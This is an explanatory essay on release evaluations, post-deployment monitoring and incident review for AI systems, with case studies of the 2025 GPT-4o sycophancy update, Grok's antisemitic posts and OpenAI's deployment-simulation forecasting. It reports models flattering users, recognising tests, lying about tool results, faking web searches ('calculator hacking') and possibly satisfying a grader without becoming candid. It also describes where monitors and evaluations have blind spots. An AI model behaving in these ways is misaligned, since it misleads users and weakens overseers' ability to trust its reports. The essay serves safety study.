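# Layered safeguards versus a single release evaluation for AI systems

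## What a release evaluation can show and what later safeguards add

A release evaluation is the set of safety tests used to decide whether to release an AI model or system. It is also called a pre-deployment evaluation because it happens before the system is put to real use. For many AI systems, this is the main safety check, and it happens only once. After release, a chatbot may answer millions of questions a day, other companies may connect it to new tools, and people may use it for purposes nobody tested. The usual response is layered safeguards, which are several checks at different points in a system's life, arranged so that one may catch what another misses. The checks after release are monitoring, incident reporting and post-deployment review.

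Estimating how much these later checks add mostly requires evidence from particular failures, but part of the answer follows from simple arithmetic about sample sizes, shared blind spots and delay.

### The four methods

The developer's own staff run the release evaluation, and outside assessors increasingly take part. Their independence varies, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) cites studies of early audits in which the developer picked and paid the "external" assessor and set the scope. The tests consist of prompts and staged tasks. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan et al., 2026), a paper from OpenAI, reports that developers across the industry use a mix of synthetic prompts, handwritten prompts and prompts from real users, which they pick for being difficult, adversarial or high in severity.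 If the results are bad, the developer can still add a mitigation, restrict access or hold the model back before any user encounters the fault.

Most release evaluations measure a model's capabilities, or what it can do. Ziosi and colleagues caution against reading a capability score as a risk estimate. Whether a capability leads to harm also depends on who uses the model and what obstacles they face.

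Monitoring is the continuing observation of a system in use, by automated classifiers, other models or people. The companies that develop or deploy the system do most of it, because they hold the records of what users typed, what the model answered and which actions it took through its tools. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, describe monitoring in stages. Fast classifiers screen inputs and outputs during the conversation, so they can in principle block a reply before it reaches anyone. Slower, more expensive classifiers re-examine whatever the fast ones flagged. Other monitors periodically review the accumulated logs and may find patterns that no single conversation would reveal. People then have to sort the alarms, most of which are false when the fault is rare. No company sees everything, because the signs of one incident may be scattered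 among the developer, a cloud provider and the firms that build products on the model.

An incident report is a notice to a developer, an authority or a public database that a system caused harm or nearly did. Users, bystanders, researchers and journalists can file one, and some laws require developers to do so. Reports come after the fact, and each usually describes a single event as one person experienced it. They are useful for revealing harm that a provider would not recognise from its logs. For example, a false accusation against a third person may look like any other answer in the logs, and only the person accused is likely to notice it.

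How an incident is defined affects what incident reports can teach. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not, such as an agent (an AI system that takes actions through tools, often over many steps) trying to delete a company's records and failing because it lacks permission. The AI Incident Database, a public collection, includes near harm in its definition of an incident, whereas the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development includes only actual harm. Sidhu and colleagues note that mature high-risk industries collect near misses systematically and that AI has no widely adopted equivalent. Near misses are therefore the most likely to go unrecorded, even though they provide evidence of failures without anyone being harmed.

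Post-deployment review is a later examination of logs, outcomes or a known incident to find failures and their causes. Investigators may reconstruct what happened in a single event and why, or look for recurring patterns across many events. Developers, auditors, regulators and academics all do it, with very different access. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) distinguishes a company's internal team, which can inspect the model and its training process, from third-party auditors, who get partial access, and outside researchers and users, who have only the inputs and outputs. Review is normally the slowest of the four methods. It may still stop a fault that is under way, but often it mainly leads to a better test or monitor for the next model.

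A post-deployment review also depends on which records were kept. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) points out that information about failures, operating conditions and exposure (how much use the system got, and of what kind) may be impossible to recover if nobody collected it from the start. Exposure is easy to forget, but without a count of uses, an investigator cannot tell whether forty reports of a fault came from a thousand runs or a billion, and so cannot calculate a rate. Preparation for the review therefore has to begin before release.

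### Rare failures and the size of the sample

A system can pass its tests and still fail in use for four reasons. The failure may be too rare to appear in the sample, people may use the system in ways the tests did not cover, the model may recognise that it is being tested, or something may change after release. Of these, only rarity can be analysed exactly.

Suppose that a failure occurs with probability p on each use, that the tests resemble real use, and that they are independent of one another. The chance that n tests in a row come out clean is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that a clean run leaves plausible, set this chance to 5% and solve for p:

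(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so p ≈ 3/n.

That is the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval. Statisticians call it the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, presented it to surgeons who were reporting zero complications from a new operation, and called it a good approximation for n above 30.

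If an AI system passes 10,000 tests without a failure, that result is still compatible with a failure rate of up to 3 in 10,000. Over 100 million uses, that rate would produce 30,000 failures. To lower the limit to one expected failure in 100 million uses, a developer would need 300 million tests without a failure.

The 30,000 is an upper bound, not a forecast, and the true rate may be a thousand times lower, or zero. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* cautions that an analyst who adopts the upper limit to be conservative, and then uses it in further predictions or decisions, can end up with a worse decision. The paper recommends starting from whatever else is known. For a language model, that might be the record of its predecessors, although this is weaker evidence when the new model differs a lot from the old ones.

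The assumptions behind the bound need as much scrutiny as the result. Ten thousand rewordings of the same request amount to far fewer than 10,000 independent trials. Release evaluations also select hard prompts on purpose, so the bound does not transfer to ordinary traffic. The real failure rate may be far below 3/n if the tests are harsher than real use, and the bound does not apply to any kind of use the tests omit.

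Developers can, to some extent, estimate the risk of rare failures even when an evaluation finds none. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025), a paper by researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere, presents a method for doing this. Evaluation sets typically hold hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day, so the method extracts more information from each query. It estimates a query's elicitation probability, which is the probability that the query leads to the bad behaviour, for instance by drawing many answers to it and counting the bad ones. Many queries that look safe after one answer have a small probability above zero. The highest of these probabilities grow in a regular way as the number of queries grows, so developers can use the growth from the worst 1% to the worst 0.1% of a thousand queries to estimate the elicitation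 probability of the worst query in 100,000.

In their tests on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to predict the risk among 90,000, and 86% of the forecasts fell within a factor of ten of the true value. These forecasts are useful, but a factor of ten is a wide margin, and 90,000 queries are still few compared with a day's traffic. When the researchers forecast the single worst query, they underestimated the risk about a third of the time, which is more dangerous than overestimating it.

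The method also assumes that test queries and real queries come from the same source. It can extrapolate far beyond a sample, but not to a type of input that the sample never contained. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) explains that if deployment includes a rare kind of input missing from the evaluation set, the forecast tends to be too low.

### Failures that a larger sample would not reveal

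Real use differs from test use partly because nobody can list all the uses in advance. Vadlamani and colleagues cite Microsoft's 2016 chatbot Tay as a case where unintended uses emerged after deployment. They also point out that a model is usually part of a larger system with its own data sources and software. A fault may lie in a connection within that system, which tests of the model alone would not exercise. More tests help with these problems only if they cover uses or connections that the earlier tests missed.

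Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested, which may change how it behaves. Williams and colleagues list it among the central limitations of current release evaluations, and how often it occurs depends heavily on how artificial the test looks. Running more prompts of the same kind tightens the 3/n bound on sampling error but doesn't address evaluation awareness. If the model behaves well because the prompts look like a test, even 10 million of them only give a precise estimate of its behavior on test-like prompts.

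A system can also change after the release decision. A developer may rewrite the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede every conversation) or retrain the model, and users may find better ways to get results out of it. Ziosi and colleagues observe that evaluators may test a model with less computing time per answer, fewer attempts and weaker tools than it will have in later deployments, so the system in use can be more capable than the one that passed. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, developers should leave a safety margin for such improvements, but Ziosi and colleagues say they often leave none.

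Williams and colleagues tracked misbehaviour rates in ChatGPT traffic and found that the rates often varied more within one model's lifetime than from one model to the next. They warn that updates to the system prompt confound this comparison, but that hardly matters to a user, since the updates are part of what changed. The finding suggests that a release evaluation becomes outdated, and that a developer who wants it to stay valid has to repeat it whenever the system changes rather than rely on a single check.

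### Independent and shared blind spots

The usual picture of layered safeguards comes from the psychologist James Reason. In *Human error*, an article for doctors, Reason (2000) compared the defences of a hazardous technology to slices of Swiss cheese. Some slices are alarms and automatic shutdowns, and others are pilots, surgeons and written procedures. Every slice has holes, which, unlike those in cheese, keep opening, shutting and moving. A hole in one slice usually does no damage, but an accident happens when the holes in many slices line up for a moment and a hazard passes through all of them.

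The attraction of the picture is multiplication. Call the share of real failures that a check does not flag its miss rate. If three checks each miss 10% of failures, and their misses are independent, then all three miss

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%.

Three mediocre checks can together match one excellent check if they fail independently. *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents*, a study of how the metaphor is understood in health care, assumes this independence when it describes the holes as opening and closing at random and lining up by chance.

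Now suppose that 5% of all failures are invisible to all three checks, for one common reason, while each check still misses 10% overall. The remaining 95% of failures behave as before: each check misses 5 points out of those 95, or about 5.3%, and all three together miss 0.053 × 0.053 × 0.053, roughly 0.015%. The combined miss rate is then

5% + 0.95 × 0.015% ≈ 5.01%.

Measuring the checks one at a time would give the same 10% as before, but the combination is fifty times worse. A fourth check with the same blind spot would change almost nothing, while one that caught half of the hidden failures would cut the total nearly in half, even if it were poor at everything else.

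Engineers call this a common-cause failure, meaning that one weakness defeats several safeguards at once. Reason's account allows for such failures. Besides the slips of people on the spot, he describes "latent conditions", decisions by designers and managers that can leave long-lasting holes in the defences, such as alarms that nobody trusts. His example of direct violations is Chernobyl, where the operators switched off successive safety systems, so the holes lined up mainly through one group's actions rather than by chance.

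AI safeguards may share weaknesses. The same model may grade the tests before release and the traffic after it, or all the monitors may read from the same log. Williams and colleagues report that, for technical reasons, they excluded conversations with file attachments both when they predicted misbehaviour and when they checked the predictions against real traffic. If attachments trigger a particular fault, the two measurements could agree perfectly and both miss it.

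The best argument for incident reports is that people can catch problems the provider's own monitoring misses. An analysis of production incidents in generative AI cloud services, cited by Sidhu and colleagues, found that people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of them. This suggests that automated coverage has large gaps, although faults in a cloud service differ from safety failures and the monitors might have caught some of those incidents later.

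The 5% in the example is invented, and nobody has a good figure for real AI systems. Ziosi and colleagues note that many AI safeguards are recent and have no sustained record in real conditions. It is also hard for a developer to measure a blind spot that all its checks share, because by definition none of them flags the failures in it. The developer learns of those failures when someone else finds them.

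### Delay and the power to intervene

A check that works after release limits harm only by shortening it. Roughly,

harm ≈ failure rate × uses per day × days until correction.

If a system is used 50 million times a day, a fault that appears once in 100,000 uses produces 500 failures daily, and 2,000 in total if the developer corrects it after four days. Those four days consist of the detection delay, which is the time from the start of a failure until someone able to act recognizes it, and then the time the correction itself takes.

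The warning has to reach someone able to act. Suppose that a new monitor flags the fault within an hour, but the alarm goes to a team that cannot change the product, and the people who can change it still don't hear about the fault until the fourth day. The total remains 2,000. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of failure modes in AI safety, makes the general point that detection without usable authority to intervene may leave a hazard unaddressed. It adds that enforced permissions and automatic containment can get around this problem in some cases, because they can stop harmful actions without anyone having to identify each danger.

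A developer who finds a fault before release can retrain the model, but Vadlamani and colleagues write that a live system needs corrections too quickly for full retraining. The quick remedy is often a rollback, which returns the system to an earlier version. This works only if there is an earlier version without the fault.

The formula treats failures as roughly equal and adds up their harms. That is fine for wrong answers about opening hours, but not when a single failure could be catastrophic, because the first failure does the harm and the length of the delay afterwards hardly matters.

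### Acting before exposure or after it

The best argument for a strong release evaluation is that it can find failures before anyone uses the model, including rare and severe ones that no one should want to discover by monitoring. A stress test can put the model directly into a situation that ordinary traffic might produce once in many millions of conversations, without harming anyone. Williams and colleagues' paper is largely a criticism of traditional evaluations as forecasts, but it calls them crucial for this purpose. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* notes, however, that deliberately provoking many severe failures may be dangerous in itself, even during an evaluation. For some systems, the developer also has no later safeguards to rely on. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, anyone can run it on their own machines, and the developer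 can't read the logs or roll the model back.

The case for the later layers starts from the four reasons above. Only these layers deal with real users, real tools and the system as it is now, and only they have a sample as large as the deployment. Vadlamani and colleagues claim that many of the most consequential behaviours emerge only after release. Their position paper does not count cases, so this claim still needs to be checked against actual failures. However, the later layers can act only after exposure has begun. A real-time filter may still block a particular harmful reply, but incident reports and reviews nearly always follow harm or a near miss.

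Few people on either side would do without the other's checks, but they disagree about whether good monitoring justifies a shorter or weaker release evaluation. It plausibly does for faults that are frequent, mild and reversible, since a few days of real use will reveal them with less effort than months of tests, provided that somebody is watching and can roll the system back. For a fault whose first occurrence cannot be undone, fast detection does not make up for a test the developer skipped.

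## The ChatGPT update of April 2025 that passed its tests

In late April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and withdrew the update within a week because it had made the model sycophantic. A sycophantic model gives answers that please the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. The updated GPT-4o flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's post-mortem, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). OpenAI had run several checks before launch, but the fault was common enough that users noticed it within about a day.

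### The checks before launch

OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o since its launch in May 2024. For each one, staff tested many small training changes separately, combined them into one model and evaluated the result.

The post-mortem describes four kinds of check. Offline evaluations ran the model on fixed sets of prompts about mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness. In spot checks, which staff called "vibe checks", experienced model designers talked with the model to judge its behavior. Safety evaluations could block a launch, but they mostly covered harm that malicious users might do and answers to high-stakes questions about suicide or health. OpenAI also measured hallucination and deception, mainly to track its overall progress. Last, in an A/B test, OpenAI gave the new model to a small number of users and compared their ratings, preferences and usage with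 those of other users.

According to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, engineers made many candidates for the April update and put the handful with the best intelligence and safety scores into A/B tests. Users preferred the answers of the winning version, which staff called HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

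### How user ratings changed the model

During reinforcement learning, OpenAI gives the model a prompt, scores its responses and adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. The score combines several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. A thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users also tend to reward agreement. OpenAI's early assessment was that this signal and the update's other changes together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

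An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose that a user presents a poor business plan. A candid answer scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.4 on user approval, while a flattering answer scores 0.5 and 0.9. If approval has weight w and the primary signal has weight 1 − w, the candid answer wins as long as

0.8(1 − w) + 0.4w > 0.5(1 − w) + 0.9w, which means w < 0.375.

If w starts at 0, a change that adds 0.15 would look harmless on its own. Three such changes bring w to 0.45, and training then favours flattery.

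The real update was more complicated than the example. OpenAI's post-mortem does not give the weights on the reward signals, and the update also included changes that were not reward signals, such as fresher data and better use of memory, the feature that lets ChatGPT draw on earlier conversations. OpenAI had seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so broadly. Still, the example helps show how changes that had each looked beneficial could do damage in combination. OpenAI did evaluate the combined model, but not for sycophancy.

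### Why the checks missed it

None of the evaluations in the launch process tracked sycophancy. OpenAI had research projects on related problems, such as emotional reliance, but had not yet made them part of that process. This is surprising because the company's Model Spec, its published description of how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy. Hill and Valentino-DeVries add that Anthropic, a competitor, had developed a sycophancy evaluation in 2022. The safety evaluations focused on malicious users, so they did not cover someone asking for an honest opinion of a business plan.

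The A/B test was misleading because it measured what users liked, which the new reward signal had also trained the model to produce. A model that had learned to flatter would therefore do well on the test because of that flaw. This is a common-cause failure, in which reliance on user approval distorted the training and also kept the test from catching the problem.

According to OpenAI, some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on testing, and some testers were more concerned about tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries give an account less favourable to the company. They report that the Model Behavior team, which was responsible for ChatGPT's tone, found HH too eager to validate users with over-the-top language, and that three employees said the team had opened a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both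 accounts could be true if that discussion never became a formal finding. Either way, OpenAI had a warning before launch but released the model because the users in the A/B test liked it.

In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a commentary with the same title as the post-mortem, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) argued that OpenAI's biggest mistake was letting automated evaluations and A/B tests overrule the testers. OpenAI also calls the decision wrong, but it is less clear what rule the company should have followed at the time. A feeling that a model is slightly off is weak evidence. OpenAI does not say how often testers had felt the same about updates that turned out fine, so nobody can tell how many false alarms a tester's veto would produce. A sycophancy evaluation would have helped because staff could have used it to check what the testers suspected.

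### Five days from rollout to rollback

OpenAI started the rollout on Thursday 24 April and completed it on Friday. Staff monitored early usage and internal signals, including user feedback, over the next two days, and by Sunday 27 April they could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night they changed the system prompt to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday they began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable and avoid new faults. Engadget's *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo* (2025) reported that all users had an older version by late Tuesday. OpenAI needed about three days to identify the problem and two more to finish correcting it. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the episode.

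The public noticed the problem sooner. On Friday 25 April a user complained on X that GPT-4o had been "feeling very yes-man like lately", and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed and said he would fix it, according to The Star's *Sam Altman admitted that ChatGPT has become 'annoying.' Here's why* (2025). More complaints followed over the weekend. If Altman's reply counts as recognition by someone able to act, the detection delay was about one day. However, he may not have meant the new update in particular, since the user had written "lately" and on Sunday Altman blamed "the last couple of" updates.

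OpenAI has not said which signal convinced its staff. The post-mortem mentions user feedback but no automated alarm, and the ratings OpenAI routinely collected had favoured the update. Public complaints were therefore probably the main signal, although the staff might have reached the same conclusion without them, perhaps later.

Automated monitoring can find a bad update if it includes a detector for the problem. In June 2025 OpenAI rolled back a new version of another model, o4-mini, less than a week after deploying it. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, it did so because automated monitoring tools had detected an increase in content flags. In April, OpenAI apparently had no comparable tool for detecting flattery.

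### What the rollback could not correct

OpenAI returned to a version from late March, known internally as GG, but Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that GG was sycophantic too. Going back further would have meant losing GG's improvements in mathematics, science and coding. OpenAI adjusted the restored model's system prompt, but the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety report for OpenAI's next main model, says that system prompts affect a model's output less than changes in training do.

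Warnings had come in March, when Altman and other leaders received a wave of emails from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe. Altman asked colleagues to look into it, but the company's investigators were searching for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, and did not yet search conversations for signs of psychological distress. Monitoring after release had much the same gap as the evaluations before it, because both concentrated on people who misuse the system.

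The rollback removed a sudden increase in sycophancy but left a milder form in place. That milder form may be harder to detect, because an A/B test compares each candidate with the version before it and may never reveal a fault that grows a little with every update. OpenAI replaced the default model with GPT-5 in August, more than four months after releasing GG.

The New York Times identified almost 50 cases in which someone went through a mental health crisis while talking with ChatGPT. Nine of these people ended up in hospital, and three died. The cases extend well beyond the five days that HH was live, and they do not establish that sycophancy caused the crises. They do show why sycophancy can be hard to classify as mild and reversible, because a rollback cannot undo what a person has already done after months of encouragement.

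Users can also resist a withdrawal. When OpenAI tried to replace GPT-4o entirely in August 2025, the backlash was so strong that it soon restored the model for paying subscribers (The Decoder, *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much*). It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. Some people had grown attached to the model because it was so affirming, which made that fault harder to correct.

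### Whether OpenAI kept its promises

After the rollback, OpenAI said it would treat behaviour problems, including hallucination, deception and personality, as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence was qualitative and the A/B test looked good. It promised to add sycophancy evaluations to the launch process and give more weight to spot checks. It also planned an opt-in "alpha" phase, in which users would try some models before launch, and said it would announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

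OpenAI published results from its sycophancy evaluations in the GPT-5 system card in August 2025. On a fixed set of messages that resemble real traffic, where a lower score means less sycophancy, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145 and GPT-5's main chat model scored 0.052, a fall of 64%. OpenAI also examined a random sample of real answers in early A/B tests and found that sycophancy had fallen by 69% in answers to free users and 75% in answers to paying users.

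In *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?*, Steven Adler, who once led OpenAI's testing for dangerous capabilities, asked what a sycophancy test would have shown if OpenAI had run one. The later scores suggest that a fairly simple offline test can detect a large difference between models, and that the difference also appears in real use. It is less certain that such a test would have stopped HH's release, because OpenAI might have compared HH with GG and seen only a modest rise in sycophancy.

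The GPT-5 figures also call for caution, because OpenAI used a sycophancy score as a reward signal when it trained the model. The system card does not say whether the evaluation used a grader independent of the one used in training. If it did not, GPT-5 could have learned to satisfy the grader without becoming as candid as its scores suggest, much as GPT-4o had learned to satisfy users.

Outside researchers have also found improvement. In October 2026, Digital Trends' *ChatGPT's yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* reported on two studies covered by the Wall Street Journal. One, involving City University of New York and King's College London, found GPT-5.2 substantially safer than GPT-4o. In the other, Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, found GPT-5.6 Sol less likely to reinforce potentially delusional beliefs. OpenAI has also widened its own tests. Its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*,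 from October 2025, introduced evaluation sets for further behaviours, including emotional reliance, and OpenAI researchers later developed a way to forecast misbehaviour from real conversations.

The other promises are harder to verify. If OpenAI holds back a model because of its personality, the public may never hear of it, and it planned the alpha phase only for "some cases". The company's communication has also been uneven. In May 2026 an OpenAI research lead wrote on social media that an update to GPT-5.5 Instant had reduced sycophancy, according to Thurrott's *OpenAI Updates GPT-5.5 Instant for Response Style and Quality*. The update's release notes describe its style and formatting but mention neither sycophancy nor any known limitations.

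The commercial pressure that favoured HH also remains. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT declared a "Code Orange" over competition and linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5% before the end of the year.

### Grok and changes without a new model

OpenAI had a new model to evaluate in April, but Elon Musk's company xAI had not released one on the day in July 2025 when its chatbot Grok began posting antisemitic comments and praise of Hitler on X. In a statement quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), xAI traced the failure to a software update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July. The update accidentally added a set of deprecated instructions to those Grok followed when it answered posts. xAI described the cause as "independent of the underlying language model" in a passage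 of the statement quoted in Wccftech's *Grok Meltdown*.

The faulty update was live for 16 hours, until xAI disabled the bot at about 3 p.m. on 8 July. The company said it had noticed the bad responses that morning, so at least three of the 16 hours passed after detection. Its engineers then found the responsible lines by experiment, including by removing parts of the instructions to see what changed. Willison (2025) reproduces the result. One line told Grok not to fear offending people who are politically correct, and others told it to reflect the tone of a post and to reply in an engaging, human way. In a hateful thread, these lines led Grok to join in. Since xAI could isolate the cause by experiment afterwards, testing the complete bot on some hateful threads before release would probably have revealed the problem.

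xAI's explanation may not cover everything. Over the 4 July weekend the company had also changed Grok's public instructions and told it not to avoid politically incorrect claims, as Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, reported. Nor was this the first such failure. Grok had engaged in Holocaust denial in May, and xAI had blamed an unauthorised modification and promised that nobody would be able to change the bot's prompts without review. The US Senate's *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025) asked which checks the company had actually introduced. Even a strict review of edits to the prompt might have missed the July fault, because the old lines returned through a change to other code.

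Small errors of this kind can last much longer when they do not cause a scandal. On 10 January 2026 OpenAI shortened the time GPT-5.2 Thinking spends on a problem in two settings and, by mistake, in a third. It restored the third setting on 4 February, 25 days later. A developer can hardly repeat a full release evaluation for every such change, but it could run a short set of behavioural tests each time on the complete product, including its prompt and surrounding code. These tests would need to cover sycophancy and hateful threads as well as malicious requests.

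## Replaying real conversations to forecast failures before release

Developers who write tests by hand can only test for failures they have thought of, and OpenAI's launch process had no test for flattery before the April 2025 update. Deployment Simulation, a method OpenAI published in June 2026, instead replays past ChatGPT conversations with an unreleased model and counts how often the new replies go wrong. Williams and colleagues compare these counts with the rates OpenAI measured after release to check how well this kind of release evaluation predicts failures in ordinary use.

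### How the replay works

The method has five steps.

1. Staff draw a random sample of user messages from recent conversations with the current model. They keep each conversation up to and including the sampled message, a part they call the prefix, and discard the rest.
2. The candidate model, which is the one awaiting release, writes the next reply to each prefix.
3. An automated auditor searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that OpenAI does not yet track.
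4. Staff add any important new kind to their list and fix a grader for each category, which is a prompt that tells another model what to look for. The share of replies that the grader flags is the forecast.
5. After release, staff run the same graders on real traffic and compare the results with the forecast.

Suppose a user planned a trip with GPT-5.2 over six messages and then asked for the total cost. To simulate the deployment of GPT-5.4, OpenAI gives it the whole exchange, including GPT-5.2's answers, and has it answer the final question. The simulation doesn't include GPT-5.4 planning the trip or the user reacting to its answer. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns in preliminary experiments but found no meaningful improvement.

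The fifth step matters most for judging the method, because a forecast of 20 bad replies in 100,000 can turn out to be wrong, and OpenAI can learn from the error. Nobody can check a score on a set of hard prompts this way, because the score alone does not predict how many users will encounter a fault.

### What OpenAI forecast, and when

The study covers about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 with the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which reason before they answer. More than half of the conversations come from GPT-5.4. OpenAI used only ChatGPT conversations from people who let it use their data to improve its models, and it removed identifying information first. It left out business accounts and products that other companies build on its models, so the rates do not describe all use of the models.

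For GPT-5.4, OpenAI forecast the rates of 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven concern disallowed content, such as hate or unsafe help with self-harm, and nine concern misaligned behaviour, such as lying about what a tool returned. GPT-5 Thinking graded the replies in both the simulation and the real traffic, so any kind of misbehaviour it misses is left out of both the forecast and the measured rates.

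OpenAI compared the forecasts with two simpler methods. One assumes that every rate is the same as it was for the previous model. The other uses Challenging Prompts, a set of real prompts that made earlier models misbehave. OpenAI already relies on this set for launch decisions, and it covers nine of the disallowed-content categories.

OpenAI registered a first set of forecasts on 6 March 2026, before it released GPT-5.4. After the release, it made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April. Nobody on the study team looked at the real rates until 21 April, so the new forecasts were blind to the outcomes, even though they were made after release. The team later found and corrected a mistyped GPT-5.2 rate and an error that had weakened the Challenging Prompts estimates.

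The table gives the number of categories in which the simulation did better than each simpler method. The p-value is the probability of an average result at least this good if the simulation had no real advantage.

| Forecasts for GPT-5.4 | Better than unchanged rates | p | Better than Challenging Prompts | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 March, before release | 11 of 20 | 0.64 | 7 of 9 | 0.13 |
| 20 April, after the pipeline update | 12 of 20 | 0.20 | 8 of 9 | 0.006 |
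| April forecasts, corrected comparison | 11 of 20 | 0.66 | 6 of 9 | 0.047 |

Blinding kept the team from adjusting its forecasts to fit the outcomes. However, the April forecasts used a better simulation than OpenAI had when it released GPT-5.4. The March forecasts are a better guide to what OpenAI could have known on release day, and they did not clearly beat either simpler method. Williams and colleagues also warn against treating the final advantage over Challenging Prompts as confirmed, because they made the corrections after seeing the outcomes.

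### Large changes and stable rates

The simulation did best at predicting the direction of large changes. Across three model changes and the nine categories that Challenging Prompts covers, the real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation got the direction right in 12 of them, and Challenging Prompts in 7.

Three of the six misses by Challenging Prompts were ties in the extremism category, where none of the models gave an unsafe answer to the test prompts. In real traffic, the rate of such answers rose from 0.1 to 2.0 per 100,000 turns (assistant replies), fell to 0.8 and then rose to 4.6. Without those ties, the gap is much smaller, with the simulation right in 9 of 10 cases and Challenging Prompts in 7. OpenAI also could not have known before release which rates would change by a factor of 1.5. Over all 27 cases, including the small changes, the simulation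 was right in 20 and Challenging Prompts in 16.

The forecast rates were also fairly close to the observed ones. Across 20 categories and three model changes (60 pairs), forecast and observed rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. OpenAI's shorter account, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), reports a median error of a factor of 1.5. If a fault occurs in 10 of 100,000 turns, a forecast with that error would be 15 or about 6.7 per 100,000.

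Yet the final analysis found no overall gain for GPT-5.4 over assuming that nothing would change (p = 0.66). This is consistent with the correlation of 0.91, because a correlation across categories mostly reflects which faults are common and which are rare. GPT-5.4 fabricated facts in about 322 of 100,000 turns and gave unsafe help with self-harm in about 4. Any forecast that roughly preserves these differences will have a high correlation, including one that repeats the previous model's rates. With the rates that Williams and colleagues list for GPT-5.4, the log-scale correlation is about 0.88 for the simulation and about 0.87 for GPT-5.2's rates.

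The statistical test behind p = 0.66 scores each forecast by how improbable it made the observed number of faults, and then averages over the categories. Errors on common faults can therefore weigh heavily. Two categories show how gains and losses offset each other:

- GPT-5.2 lied about tools in 65 of 100,000 turns and GPT-5.4 in 207. The simulation forecast 198, so it caught a threefold rise that the old rate missed.
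- GPT-5.2 fabricated facts in 268 of 100,000 turns and GPT-5.4 in 322. The simulation forecast 127, so the old rate was much closer.

These two nearly cancel out, and a third category, calculator hacking, shifted the average against the simulation. With only 20 categories, a few can decide the result, and a p-value of 0.66 does not show that the two methods are equally good. The simulation had the smaller error in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the 9 that changed less. It is useful when a new model behaves differently from the old one, but otherwise the old rate is hard to improve on.

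In eight categories, the forecast rate for GPT-5.4 differed from GPT-5.2's real rate by a factor of at least 1.5. Five of these rates then moved in the forecast direction. The other three were forecast to fall but rose, which is the worse kind of mistake because it makes a model look safer than it is. A developer has to decide on the release before knowing whether the forecast has the direction right.

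A developer can reduce this problem by comparing simulations of the old and new models, as Williams and colleagues do to predict whether a rate will rise or fall. For hate, the simulated rate rose from 14.3 to 25.1, while the real rate rose from 17.8 to 39.0. Both simulated rates were too low, but the simulations correctly predicted an increase.

### Calculator hacking and the two sources of error

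The largest error for GPT-5.4 concerned calculator hacking, in which a model uses its browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had searched the web. The behaviour appeared with GPT-5.1. Williams and colleagues later found that their automated audit, run on a simulated deployment of that model, would have revealed the problem before release. This is encouraging because nobody had to write a test for calculator hacking first. But the behaviour was fairly common, and it was the only significant new misalignment OpenAI knows of in this ChatGPT traffic, so most of the evidence that the audit can find new failures comes from one example.

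Forecasting how often the known fault would return proved harder. GPT-5.2 engaged in calculator hacking in 11.0 of every 100,000 turns. OpenAI forecast that the rate would fall to 1.7 for GPT-5.4, but it rose to 35.2, about 21 times the forecast.

Two things can make a forecast wrong. People may use the new model differently from the old one, or the simulated environment may differ from the real product. To separate them, Williams and colleagues ran another simulation after release, in which GPT-5.4 replied to prefixes from its own deployment. If F is the original forecast, S the rate in this second simulation and R the real rate, then

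F / R = (F / S) × (S / R).

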